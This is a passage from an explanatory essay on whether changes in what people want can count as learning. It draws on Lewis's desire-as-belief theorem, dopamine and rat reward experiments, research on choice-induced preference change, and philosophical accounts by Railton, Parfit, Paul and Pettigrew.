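4. So C(G | A) = C(G). In other words, A and G are probabilistically independent.
5. But a person can easily learn something that destroys this independence, so the first claim can't hold in general.

Suppose a lecturer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the department will appoint a candidate (A) and a 0.6 chance that appointing the candidate would be good (G), and treats A and G as independent. A well-informed and cynical colleague then tells the lecturer that the department turns people away only when it would be good to appoint them. The lecturer must now rule out the case in which A and G are both false.

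| | At first | After the colleague's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed, and it is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Appointed, and it is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Not appointed, though it would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Not appointed, and it would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credence that appointing her is good, C(G) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The same credence given that she is appointed, C(G \| A) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

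By the first step, the appointment now has a desirability of 0.75. If the lecturer then hears that it has gone ahead, its desirability must drop to 0.6, but the third step rules this out. Bradley and List use different evidence, that A and G are not both true. With the same starting numbers, this lowers the credence in G to 0.43 and the credence in G given A to 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that claiming only that desirability is close to the credence, or proportional to it, would not help, because the gap can be large.

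### Ways around the theorem

The third step looks doubtful in this example. The colleague's remark made the lecturer more confident that the appointment would be good only because the candidate might be turned away. When she hears that the department has appointed the candidate, she should drop the extra confidence. Bradley and List note more generally that if A is correlated with its own goodness, it is unsurprising if learning A changes how good A seems. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when the third step is implausible. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that this step even conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis was using.

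Another repair is to set desirability equal to C(G | A) from the start. The appointment then has a desirability of 0.6 before the remark, after it, and after the news. This fits how people choose, since someone deciding whether to bring A about should consider how good A would be if it happened.

However, Stefánsson and Bradley also refute every version of the thesis that has only two levels of goodness, without using Lewis's third step. Two levels were never very plausible, since someone may be certain that a hot bath and an end to a war would both be good, and still want the end to the war far more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. If the appointment would be worth 10 if the candidate flourishes and 2 if she doesn't, and the chance that she flourishes is 0.6, its expected goodness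 is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. This proposal is consistent with decision theory and resembles Jeffrey's formula. But Broome thinks that Humeans should accept it too, so it can't show that they are wrong about desire.

Two other ways around Lewis's argument keep the original equation, but both make learning harder. In one, Bradley and List show that the equation is consistent with Lewis's third step if we separate evaluative facts from all others and treat the two kinds as independent. Learning a non-evaluative fact then never changes a person's credence about what is good. The lawyer could still find out that partners spend their days on dull paperwork, and want partnership less as a result. But nothing that happened to her at the firm could change how good she thinks a fully described life of that kind is. This is close to Hume's own view. Anyone who wants to allow that people can learn from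 experience what is good should prefer to give up the third step.

Hájek and Pettit point out that Lewis assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the person's state of mind. If it instead means something like "I approve of A", the proposition changes when her attitudes change, and Lewis's proof no longer works. Lewis thought this was too easy a way around his proof. Another objection is that if one person called something good and another called it bad, they would not be disagreeing, since each would only be reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that if both assume that their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

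Even if this reply to Lewis succeeds, it doesn't help with the working test. If what is good for the lawyer to want depends on what she now approves of, the standard changes whenever she changes her mind. Hájek and Pettit suggest another version that does better, in which the *right* option for a person is the one that maximises goodness as far as she can tell, and goodness itself doesn't depend on her. The standard for her final ends could then stay fixed while her estimates changed.

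Lewis's theorem is therefore a problem mainly for those who equate the strength of a desire with a credence. It doesn't apply to Hazlett's claim about accuracy, because he doesn't say that people want things as much as they believe them to be good. In the cases he relies on, people want something good without believing that it is good.

### Facts about goodness, and access to them

If there are facts about what is good, and desires can respond to them, a change in an intrinsic desire can be learning in the full sense. The cruel man who comes to want kinder things can then get closer to the truth about what is good. Hume denied that this is possible, and Tooming's standard can't guarantee it. The lawyer may have learned not only that she doesn't enjoy life as a law firm partner, but also that such a life is not worth having.

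A philosopher who claims that desires can be right or wrong about what is good has to defend the existence of facts about what is good, which few Humeans will grant. The philosopher also has to explain how anyone finds out about these facts. The lawyer's boredom is good evidence about whether the job satisfies her, but it is evidence about whether the job is *good* only if boredom has something to do with badness. She can't check whether it does by having more experiences of the same kind.

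Those who think of desires as appearances of value can say that desires are the evidence, and that we check one appearance against others, as when we touch a stick that looks bent. But touch tells us about the stick independently of how it looks. If all our evidence about goodness consists of desires and feelings, people who share a bias, such as a preference for their own children, could compare their desires without ever discovering it. Hazlett calls this preference an illusion because he compares it with a general view about what is absolutely good. He needs grounds for trusting that view more than the desires it overrules.

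## What do experiments show about how desires change?

If desires respond to how satisfying things turn out to be, something in the brain has to register when an outcome is better or worse than expected. The best-known candidate is a group of midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Researchers have recorded these neurons and observed how rats and people behave when their circumstances change. Some of the changes in desire they found look like learning what a thing is worth, while others happen without any new experience of the thing.

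### Dopamine and prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons with an algorithm for learning from reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons fired more when a reward arrived unexpectedly. They did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. They also fired in response to a surprising cue that predicted a reward.

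The algorithm is a version of the simple update rule that works from moment to moment. If we leave out its discount for delay, the prediction error is:

error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a monkey has learned that juice worth 1 always follows a light, and the light comes on without warning.

| Event | Reward now | Expected from here on | Expected a moment ago | Error |
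|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives with no light | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The neurons' firing rises, stays level or falls in line with the last column. Later work showed that the signal can also cause learning. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts a reward, it normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the reward no longer surprises it. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

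The monkey's expectation of juice passes the working test. The amount of juice that follows the light doesn't depend on what the monkey expects, and the juice it receives moves its expectation closer to the true amount. But the experiment assumes that juice is a reward, so it can't show whether wanting juice was correct. It also doesn't settle the dispute between Railton and Fyfe, since Fyfe could call the monkey's expectation a belief. Steinberg's experiment with rats shows that the mechanism can also run without evidence, because the researchers produced the error signal themselves.

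The prediction-error account has also needed revision. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons connected to different brain regions behave differently, and that dopamine release can ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and dopamine contributes to learning even when there is no reward. A rival theory, ANCCR, holds that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to find its causes. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) argues that this theory explains the ramps better, because they depend on the time between trials. The dispute continued in January 2026, when *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defended ANCCR against an experiment that seemed to refute it.

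If dopamine signals errors about *what* will happen as well as how good it will be, the same system also corrects what everyone would call beliefs. Finding prediction errors in the brain would then be only weak evidence that desires have their own learning process.

### Thirsty rats and sugar water

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and other psychologists have studied how rats adjust when a change in hunger or thirst makes a reward more or less valuable. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty. The rats worked harder for the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

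Balleine found the same with hunger in 1992, according to *Animal emotion*. He trained well-fed rats to press a lever for protein-rich pellets or a carbohydrate solution, both new to them. He then made some of the rats hungry and counted how often they pressed when no food came. If food had come, the rats could have discovered during the test how good it was and adjusted. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Only rats that had previously eaten one of these foods while hungry changed how much they pressed.

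Psychologists call this incentive learning, and it passes the working test if satisfaction is the standard. How rewarding sugar solution is to a thirsty rat doesn't depend on how hard the rat works for it. Drinking it while thirsty gives the rat evidence, and how hard it works then better matches how rewarding the solution is. The rat need not have been wrong before, though. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) interprets such studies as showing that animals learn in which bodily states an outcome is desirable. A rat that has drunk sugar solution only when hungry has an accurate value for that state and none for thirst, so drinking it when thirsty supplies the missing value.

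These rats are a little like the graduate who believes a survey about partners' satisfaction but keeps wanting to be a partner until the job itself disappoints her. The resemblance is limited, because nobody could tell the rats that sugar solution is good when you are thirsty. Perhaps they had no belief about this until they drank it, and what they wanted then changed to fit the new belief, as Fyfe would expect.

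### An instant want for salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013) found in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* that a want can also change before any such experience. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid into the cage. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

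After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. These rats had never been short of salt. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt water, and the rats went to it at once, sniffing and gnawing it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable.

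The researchers gave the rats the salt water only after this test. The rats now licked their lips and paws, as they do for pleasant tastes, and gaped in disgust less than half as much as before. Five days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again. They had not tasted the very salty water since the day they liked it, so learning only from experience would have made the lever, if anything, a little more attractive.

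How could the lever become attractive when every memory of it was bad? Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). If we ignore rewards further in the future, it comes to:

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

The factor κ stands for the current state of the body and brain. It is 1 during training, so its logarithm is 0 and the pull equals the learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and salt depletion raises κ to 55. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the pull rises to about +2 with no change in what the rat has learned.

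The formula describes the jump, but it doesn't explain why the sugar lever stayed the same. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that the rat's brain must have stored the salt lever's link to a salty taste separately from how nasty that taste was. Depletion could then change the value of saltiness and of the lever that predicts it without changing the value of sugar. If the brain had stored only that the salt lever was bad, the rat would have stayed away from it.

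Whether this change passes the working test depends on what we count as evidence. Salt really was more satisfying to the depleted rats, so their want moved towards that standard. But they had no new information about the lever or the taste. The bodily signals of depletion could count as evidence, since they reliably accompany salt tasting good. However, the 2009 paper also reports that amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine, can strengthen the pull of a cue for sugar, and a dose of amphetamine is no evidence about sugar. The salt result therefore looks more like a mere change than like learning, although the change suited the rats' new condition.

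### Why some wants wait for a taste

The two sets of results seem to conflict. Thirsty rats had to drink sugar solution before they would work harder for it, while salt-depleted rats were attracted to the lever immediately. Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments even salt-depleted rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while depleted.

Dayan and Berridge explain this by the kind of behaviour each experiment measured. A rat that presses a lever to get food may judge the food by remembering what it was like, so if its only memories of strong salt are nasty, it has no reason to press. The rats in the salt study were instead attracted to the cue itself, a lever they gnawed even though pressing it had never delivered salt. This attraction seems to depend directly on the state of the body.

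So the same rat might find a salt cue irresistible and still do no work to get salt. Burdman's point that a desire can be strong in one way and weak in another applies here, because one kind of wanting seems to depend more closely on experience than the other. Asking whether the rat "really" wants salt would therefore be misleading.

In the salt study, wanting changed ahead of experience, but attraction to a cue can also lag behind a change in the reward's value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* describes 48 rats that had learned that a cue predicted sugar. The researchers gave some of them sugar solution and then an injection that made them ill. The others received the same drink and injection on different days, so they had no reason to connect the two. Pairing the sugar with illness did not stop rats from approaching the cue, but it did reduce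 their visits to the place where the sugar arrived.

### Wanting more without liking more

Berridge uses "liking" for the pleasure an outcome gives and "wanting" for the pull of a reward or its cue, which he also calls incentive salience. The pleasure often depends on the state of the body. For example, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that coolness is more pleasant when one is hot and that seawater becomes rewarding when one is short of sodium. In such cases wanting and liking usually rise together, but researchers can measure them separately in rats, wanting by how eagerly a rat approaches something and liking by its facial reactions to the taste.

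In an earlier paper, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Terry Robinson (a different Robinson) reviewed the literature and tested what rats could still do after losing dopamine (Berridge and Robinson, 1998). They concluded that dopamine makes animals want rewards but produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it. Steinberg's experiment is evidence against their claim about learning, although a signal can be enough to cause learning without being necessary for it.

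Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the reward system, may not be necessary for every want. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers blocked dopamine receptors there and found no effect on salt appetite. Robinson and Berridge had seen a large rise in activity in that region when salt-depleted rats encountered the salt lever. However, they measured activity in only 21 rats, divided among four conditions, and the activity may have accompanied the want without causing it.

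The distinction explains how an addict's craving can outlast the pleasure, as Railton noted. Berridge and Aldridge separate how good a person remembers an outcome being, how good they predict it will be, how good it is when it comes, and how strongly they are drawn to choose it. Berridge and Aldridge explain relapse by a surge in how strongly the person is drawn to choose the drug. A former smoker could remember that the last cigarette was disappointing and correctly expect the next one to be too, but still light it when a friend puts a packet on the table.

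Other researchers explain addiction by prediction error. They propose that the drug acts on dopamine directly, so each dose produces a positive error however much the user already expects. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker a satisfaction of 0.3, and each one produces an error of at least +0.1. At a learning rate of 0.2, the value he places on a cigarette rises by at least 0.02 each time. After 50 cigarettes, that value has risen by at least 1, although the satisfaction is still 0.3. With a normal reward, the error would have shrunk to zero as the value approached 0.3.

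If satisfaction is the standard, the smoker's want fails the working test on both explanations, but for different reasons. If the drug produces a false error signal, his brain is learning in its usual way from misleading input, as the traveller would from an out-of-date departure board. If the drug amplifies the pull of cues, his estimate of the drug may be quite accurate without affecting how much he wants it. Better information about how unsatisfying cigarettes are would then not be enough to stop the craving. Dudhabhate and Costa say there is still extensive debate about whether faulty prediction errors explain addiction.

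### Does choosing change what people want?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment that researchers still use. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes its three steps. People rate a set of items, such as household goods, choose between two they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before, or the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that a close choice is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding they chose well.

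In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose many people rate two posters 6 out of 10. The ratings are rough, and each person's real liking for each poster is equally likely to be 5 or 7. Half of them like both posters equally. The other half like one poster at 7 and the other at 5, and choose the one they like more. If the second ratings are right on average, the chosen posters will average 6.5 and the rejected ones 5.5, even though nobody's liking for either poster has changed.

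One way to deal with this is to have a second group rate the posters twice before choosing. The same gap should appear between the posters they later choose and those they reject, even though the choice can't have caused it. Choosing changes preferences only if the gap is larger in people who choose after the first rating but before the second. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies that ignored the objection. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of studies that avoided the problem and concluded that choices do change preferences.

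Another solution is a blind choice, in which people can't see what they are choosing, so the choice reveals nothing about what they like. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people made blind choices between landscape pictures they had rated equally. The gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected pictures did not grow. The authors expected only a small effect, which a study of this size could easily miss. *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, by contrast, reports that arbitrary choices led people to prefer the faces they had chosen.

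It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* recounts two earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, changed ratings of books stayed the same for half an hour. In the other, people who chose between jobs showed no change at first, and after 4 minutes they seemed to regret their choice. After 15 minutes they favoured the job they had chosen, and after 90 minutes the effect had gone. Both studies came before Chen and Risen's objection, but rough ratings alone would not explain why people first turned against their choice and then favoured it. Ninety minutes is also too short to tell us much about standing desires.

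If someone's ratings are rough, as in the statistical objection, she could also learn from her own choice, because it is further evidence of what she likes. In the poster example, a person who has just chosen a poster would be right to raise her estimate of how much she likes it from 6 to 6.5. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) proposes that people do learn about their preferences by observing what they choose and making sense of it. They form a belief about their desires, which can be wrong. In one experiment, people tasted jams and picked a favourite, and the experimenters secretly switched it for another. Participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Similarly, when the lawyer says that partnership isn't the life she wants after all, this may partly be a story she has worked out from her own behaviour.

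If a blind choice does make someone like a picture more, the change fails the working test, because the choice gives her no evidence about the picture. Any extra pleasure she gets from it can't count in favour of the change, since the change produced that pleasure.

### Learning the value of made-up fruit

Economists have tried to study preference learning by fixing in advance the preferences that people have to discover. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 people play an online game in which they spent a small budget on imaginary fruit. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points, which the researchers converted into money. Players saw only a rough guess of each value, which could be off by up to 25 points in some games and 49 in others. If a player bought one unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. Players could always buy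 bread instead, which they knew was worth 65 points.

Trying a new fruit therefore meant giving up something else, and many players stopped trying new fruits before they had tried them all. Among those who played 20 rounds, only half tried every fruit. About 86 per cent tried nothing new in the last three rounds, but only 58 per cent had discovered every fruit that was better than bread.

Players' beliefs also became too pessimistic. Suppose two fruits are both worth 72, but a player guesses 90 for the first and 55 for the second. She buys the first and corrects her guess. She thinks the second is worse than bread, so she never tries it and never finds out that it is better. Players corrected their overestimates by buying the fruit, but many of their underestimates survived. By round 20, the fruits that players had never tried were worth on average about 15 points more than they believed.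 Players still earned about 95 per cent of the possible points in the final round. Delaney and colleagues think the losses could be larger with houses, jobs or partners, which are harder to sample.

The result makes it harder to infer a person's underlying preferences from her choices. If her choices have settled down, she may have found what she values, or she may just have stopped trying new things. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, reach the same conclusion in a mathematical model, where choices eventually become stable but need not match true preferences. In the model, people are less likely to learn what they like if they are impatient, averse to risk or poor. A graduate who can't afford to leave law for a year might never find out that she would prefer teaching, and her steady career would look like evidence that law suits her.

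Players' choices in the game also didn't reliably show what they knew. In about a fifth of choices, players bought a fruit they had already tried even though they knew another available fruit was worth more. Their reasons for wanting fruit had not changed, so an observer would have been wrong to infer new preferences from these choices.

The players' estimates clearly pass the working test, because the researchers had set the true values and the software revealed them. But the players learned only how many points each fruit was worth. They presumably wanted money throughout, and fruit only as a means to it. The experiment can show how people explore when they don't know what will earn them money, but it can't show an intrinsic desire being corrected.

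### What is the change measured against?

Outside such a game, experimenters can't look up the true values, so whether they should count a change as learning depends on the standard they use to judge it.

If the standard is how satisfying salt is, it is doubtful whether the rats in the salt study learned anything. But *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite as a way of keeping the body in balance. If a want for salt is correct when the body needs salt, signals that the body is short of salt are clearly evidence that the want is correct. The change in the rats then meets all three conditions, even though they had not tasted anything. If someone with high blood pressure enjoys salty food, her want for it meets the standard of satisfaction but fails the standard of health. We can't determine which standard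 her desire ought to meet by measuring her dopamine.

It also wouldn't settle the lawyer's case. A recording might show that her days as a partner kept producing negative prediction errors, which would confirm that the job was less rewarding than she had expected, but the recording might look much the same if she was depressed that year. And if Hazlett is right that desires should be judged by what is good, we would still have to ask whether a partner's life is good, which an electrode can't measure.

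## What else could make a change an improvement?

Perhaps desires can't be true or false, either because nothing is good in the way Hazlett's view requires or because desires don't respond to what is good. Even then, the lawyer might be better off no longer wanting to be a partner, and a smoker would have reason to welcome a pill that ended his craving. To call either change an improvement, we need a standard other than truth. Four possible standards are how a desire affects other desires, whether it would survive better information, whether the right person endorses it, and how it came about.

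### Effects on other desires

Alonzo Fyfe denies that things have an "actual value" for desires to match, but he doesn't think all desires are equally worth having. He argues in *On Desire 2018. Part 55* that a desire can be more or less useful because it can help fulfil or thwart other desires. He says people judge everything else the same way, from kitchen utensils to blog posts. In his main example, a person trusts too much when her trust exposes her to an undue risk of harm, and too little when her lack of trust deprives her of the advantages of dealing with other people.

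Suppose a shopkeeper makes £20 on each customer who buys on credit and pays later, and loses £80 on each one who never pays. Giving credit is worthwhile for her only if the chance of payment is above 80 per cent, where the expected gain (0.8 × £20) equals the expected loss (0.2 × £80). She is too trusting if she gives credit to people with a 60 per cent chance of paying, and not trusting enough if she insists on 95 per cent. After several bad debts she might become warier and end up close to the right level. This change passes the working test, because the right level doesn't depend on how trusting she is and the bad debts are evidence about it. Fyfe accepts that trust can have a "true value" in this sense, insisting only that the value depends on what else she wants and that those other desires are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves.

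Whether a change is an improvement therefore depends on which other desires count. When Fyfe discusses trust, he mentions only the desires of the person who trusts. If the customers' desires count too, the shopkeeper should probably give credit more freely, because people who are short of money want their groceries badly. The answer also depends on whether we use the person's earlier desires or her present ones. As a graduate, the lawyer wanted a high income and her colleagues' admiration, and losing interest in partnership would have made both harder to get. Now she wants evenings with her friends, which partnership prevents, so losing interest in it is an improvement only if we judge it by her present desires.

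The main objection is that desires can fit together well and still be terrible. A torturer might enjoy his work, admire his colleagues and want promotion. If he began to pity his victims, his pity would thwart almost everything else he wanted. Fyfe can reply that the victims' desires also count, and that the torturer's desire severely thwarts them.

But a large crowd might want to see one person suffer. A defender of Fyfe can reply that the crowd's desire can be judged too. If the crowd stopped wanting to see suffering, nobody's desires would need to be thwarted, whereas the victim could hardly stop wanting to avoid pain. This is a good reply, but it relies on counting everyone's desires equally. Fyfe's claim that we judge desires by their effects on other desires doesn't require this, and the torturer may see no reason to do it.

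### Information

Another possible standard is what a person would want if she knew more. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. This standard explains how he can be mistaken about what to care about, without assuming that anything is good regardless of what people want.

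The philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or result from, "cognitive psychotherapy", which he defined as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The person thinks about the facts clearly and repeatedly, and sees whether she still wants the thing. The woman who craves the watch might remind herself each evening that the confident people in the advertisements are models who may not own one. If her craving fades, Brandt would call it irrational.

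Cravings for drugs are a problem for this test, because they can survive all the facts and would then seem to count as rational.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, offers a version that avoids this result. He imagines a person who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and who reasons flawlessly about how to achieve his ends. He then asks what this person would want himself to want if he were back in his original, less informed situation. A fully informed smoker might still crave cigarettes but want his less informed self to be free of the craving.

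Railton's own example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His adviser would want him to want clear fluids, although Lonnie finds them distasteful. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not.

The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog post *Against utilitarianism*, asks why an informed desire should have more authority than an actual one. People check the batteries in a watch, he argues, because they want its reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading *made* it that time, they would have no such reason to check. Likewise, if desires determine what is good for a person, it is unclear why she should improve them first.

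Railton's answer is that facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make clear fluids good for him, not the adviser's opinion. The same facts explain what the adviser would say. But this answer makes the standard look more like truth than it did at first. Railton describes actual wants as better or worse approximations of what is best for the person. A follower of Hume could accept facts of this kind, since they concern only what someone would want under certain conditions.

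### Can one adviser judge every life?

Loeb (1995), who rejects full-information theories, calls them "enormously popular". Several critics doubt that the adviser could do the job at all.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and facing the facts may well remove this aversion. Velleman objects that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they are presented. A table of sunshine hours might have no effect on the professor, while a film of the beach might persuade him to go. If neither presentation is the right one, there may be no single answer to what he would want once he knew the facts.

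David Sobel raises a further problem about knowing what a life is like. To compare life as a partner with life as a teacher, the adviser may need first-hand experience of both. As the blogger gwern outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel considers one adviser who lives the lives one after another and another who forgets each life before starting the next. The first has already been a partner when she becomes a teacher, so she can't experience teaching as someone who has never done anything else would. The second can, but she may prefer law while she is a lawyer and teaching while she is a teacher, and she doesn't yet have a way to combine the two judgements. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) concludes that the whole approach is unworkable.

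Rosati (1995) doubts that one personality could take in such different lives. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of deliberate obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that people may not care what their advisers want. Someone who lacks empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who has it, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover tells her to. Rosati thinks the theory ties people too closely to their current motives, even though their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals can be among her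 motives.

Norlin doesn't think Rosati has shown that the adviser is impossible. He suggests a more modest theory, in which full information means everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern makes a similar reply to Sobel, who in his view demands an adviser that never makes mistakes. Ordinary people often compare lives well enough despite making mistakes. Railton also allows ties, so several lives could be equally good for the same person.

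These replies defend the standard in cases like Lonnie's, where almost any way of learning the facts would lead to the same advice, but they help less with careers. Railton admits that his account relies on "a big 'if'", namely that the order in which someone acquires information has no lasting effect on what she wants. If the order does matter, as it might with law and teaching, full information supports no single verdict on the lawyer.

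Acquired tastes are also a problem for full-information accounts. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who feels miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, although it is broadcasting only boring news. There is a music festival near his flat. His fully informed adviser might want him to go because he already loves music, but then the standard depends on what he wants now. The adviser might instead want him to go because he would love music if he were fully informed, but Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David, who feels nothing for music, any reason to go. If we can tell what the adviser would want only by assuming that music is good for David, the account is circular.

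Railton could reply that David's capacity to love music is as much a fact about him as dehydration is about Lonnie. Railton includes a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the relevant facts. But David could probably also come to love wrestling or stamp collecting. To recommend music, his adviser needs some way of ranking the people he might become, which is the problem Rosati raised.

### Endorsement by the earlier self

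People often have views about how they might change, so we could also count a change as an improvement if the person actually approved of it beforehand.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses. Parfit defends her refusal on the grounds that she made her promise to the young man, and her husband, who is only that man's later self, can't release her from it.

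Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this treats the two selves inconsistently. If they are distinct enough that the older man can't release her from the promise, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land. Beck also points out that the husband still has many of his memories, projects and character traits, so he may keep some right to release her.

Parfit accepts that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. A man can't plausibly escape blame for robbing a bank by saying only his past self did it. But Parfit thinks the wife may sincerely find that talking about two successive selves best expresses what she believes about her husband.

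Even if we settle who made the promise, it isn't clear why the earlier self should judge the change. Suppose instead that the young man despises the peasants and worries that age will make him generous. He signs a document that keeps the land in the family and makes his wife promise never to let him give it away. The structure is the same, but far fewer people would want this wife to refuse if he later changed his mind. If we side with the socialist, we probably do so because we prefer his ideals, not because he held them first.

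The earlier self may also have no opinion about the change. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people keep meeting situations they had never considered and so had formed no values about. The woman who had never thought about watches, for example, had no view on whether she should come to want one.

### Changes that produce their own approval

After a change in what a person wants, the change itself may cause her to approve of it. Her approval may therefore not show that the change was an improvement, even though knowing what the new desire is like might seem to make her a better judge.

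In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it recommends it. A human can't know what a vampire's life is like, and anyone who becomes a vampire will value what vampires value. Paul thinks some real choices, such as having a first child, are similar. New parents often say they wouldn't go back. This may be because they have discovered something valuable, or because having a child makes people glad to have one, whatever they valued before.

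Suppose a student loves music. One pill would make her love law instead and feel glad that she took it, and another would do the same for teaching. She will later approve of her choice whichever pill she takes, and also if she takes neither and keeps loving music. So she can't use later approval to decide which pill to take, or whether to take one at all.

The same problem affects public policy. A nudge arranges choices to steer people without forbidding anything. Supporters of nudges often consider one legitimate if the people it affects judge that it made them better off. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test fails when a nudge leads to a transformative experience, since people then approve of the nudge only because it changed their values.

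One response is to accept the later verdict. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt had they never led it. The student's lives as a lawyer and as a teacher could then be equally good for her. This is a consistent view about which lives go well, but it would be a poor test of whether someone may change her, because it gives no grounds for objecting to slipping either pill into her coffee. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they would become. This gives the student a reason to try something new but no way to rank the results.

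A change in what someone wants might be an improvement if it fits their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes can judge his craving now, without consulting a past or future self. This test works well when his first-order and higher-order desires conflict, but a change can alter both. If the advertisements are effective enough, the woman may crave the watch and also want to be the kind of person who cares about watches. She would then approve of her craving because of the same advertisements that caused it, so her approval wouldn't show that the change was an improvement.

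### Weighing the selves against each other

If no single self should decide, perhaps all of them should have a say. Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while his values as a parent might favour adoption. He proposes treating himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of their values.

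Suppose someone rates both options on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are made up and leave out past selves. Each future self rates the life he would be leading.

| | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Present self's rating | 4 | 6 |
| Future self's rating of that life | 9 | 6 |
| Average if the future self counts for 20% | 5 | 6 |
| Average if the future self counts for 50% | 6.5 | 6 |

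He should adopt only if his future self counts for more than 40 per cent. Weighting the ratings in this way reduces the problem of self-produced approval but does not remove it. If his future self counts for 20 per cent, even a future rating of 10 would raise the average for adoption only to 5.2, which is too low to outweigh his present doubts. At 50 per cent, a pill that guaranteed enthusiasm could easily outweigh them.

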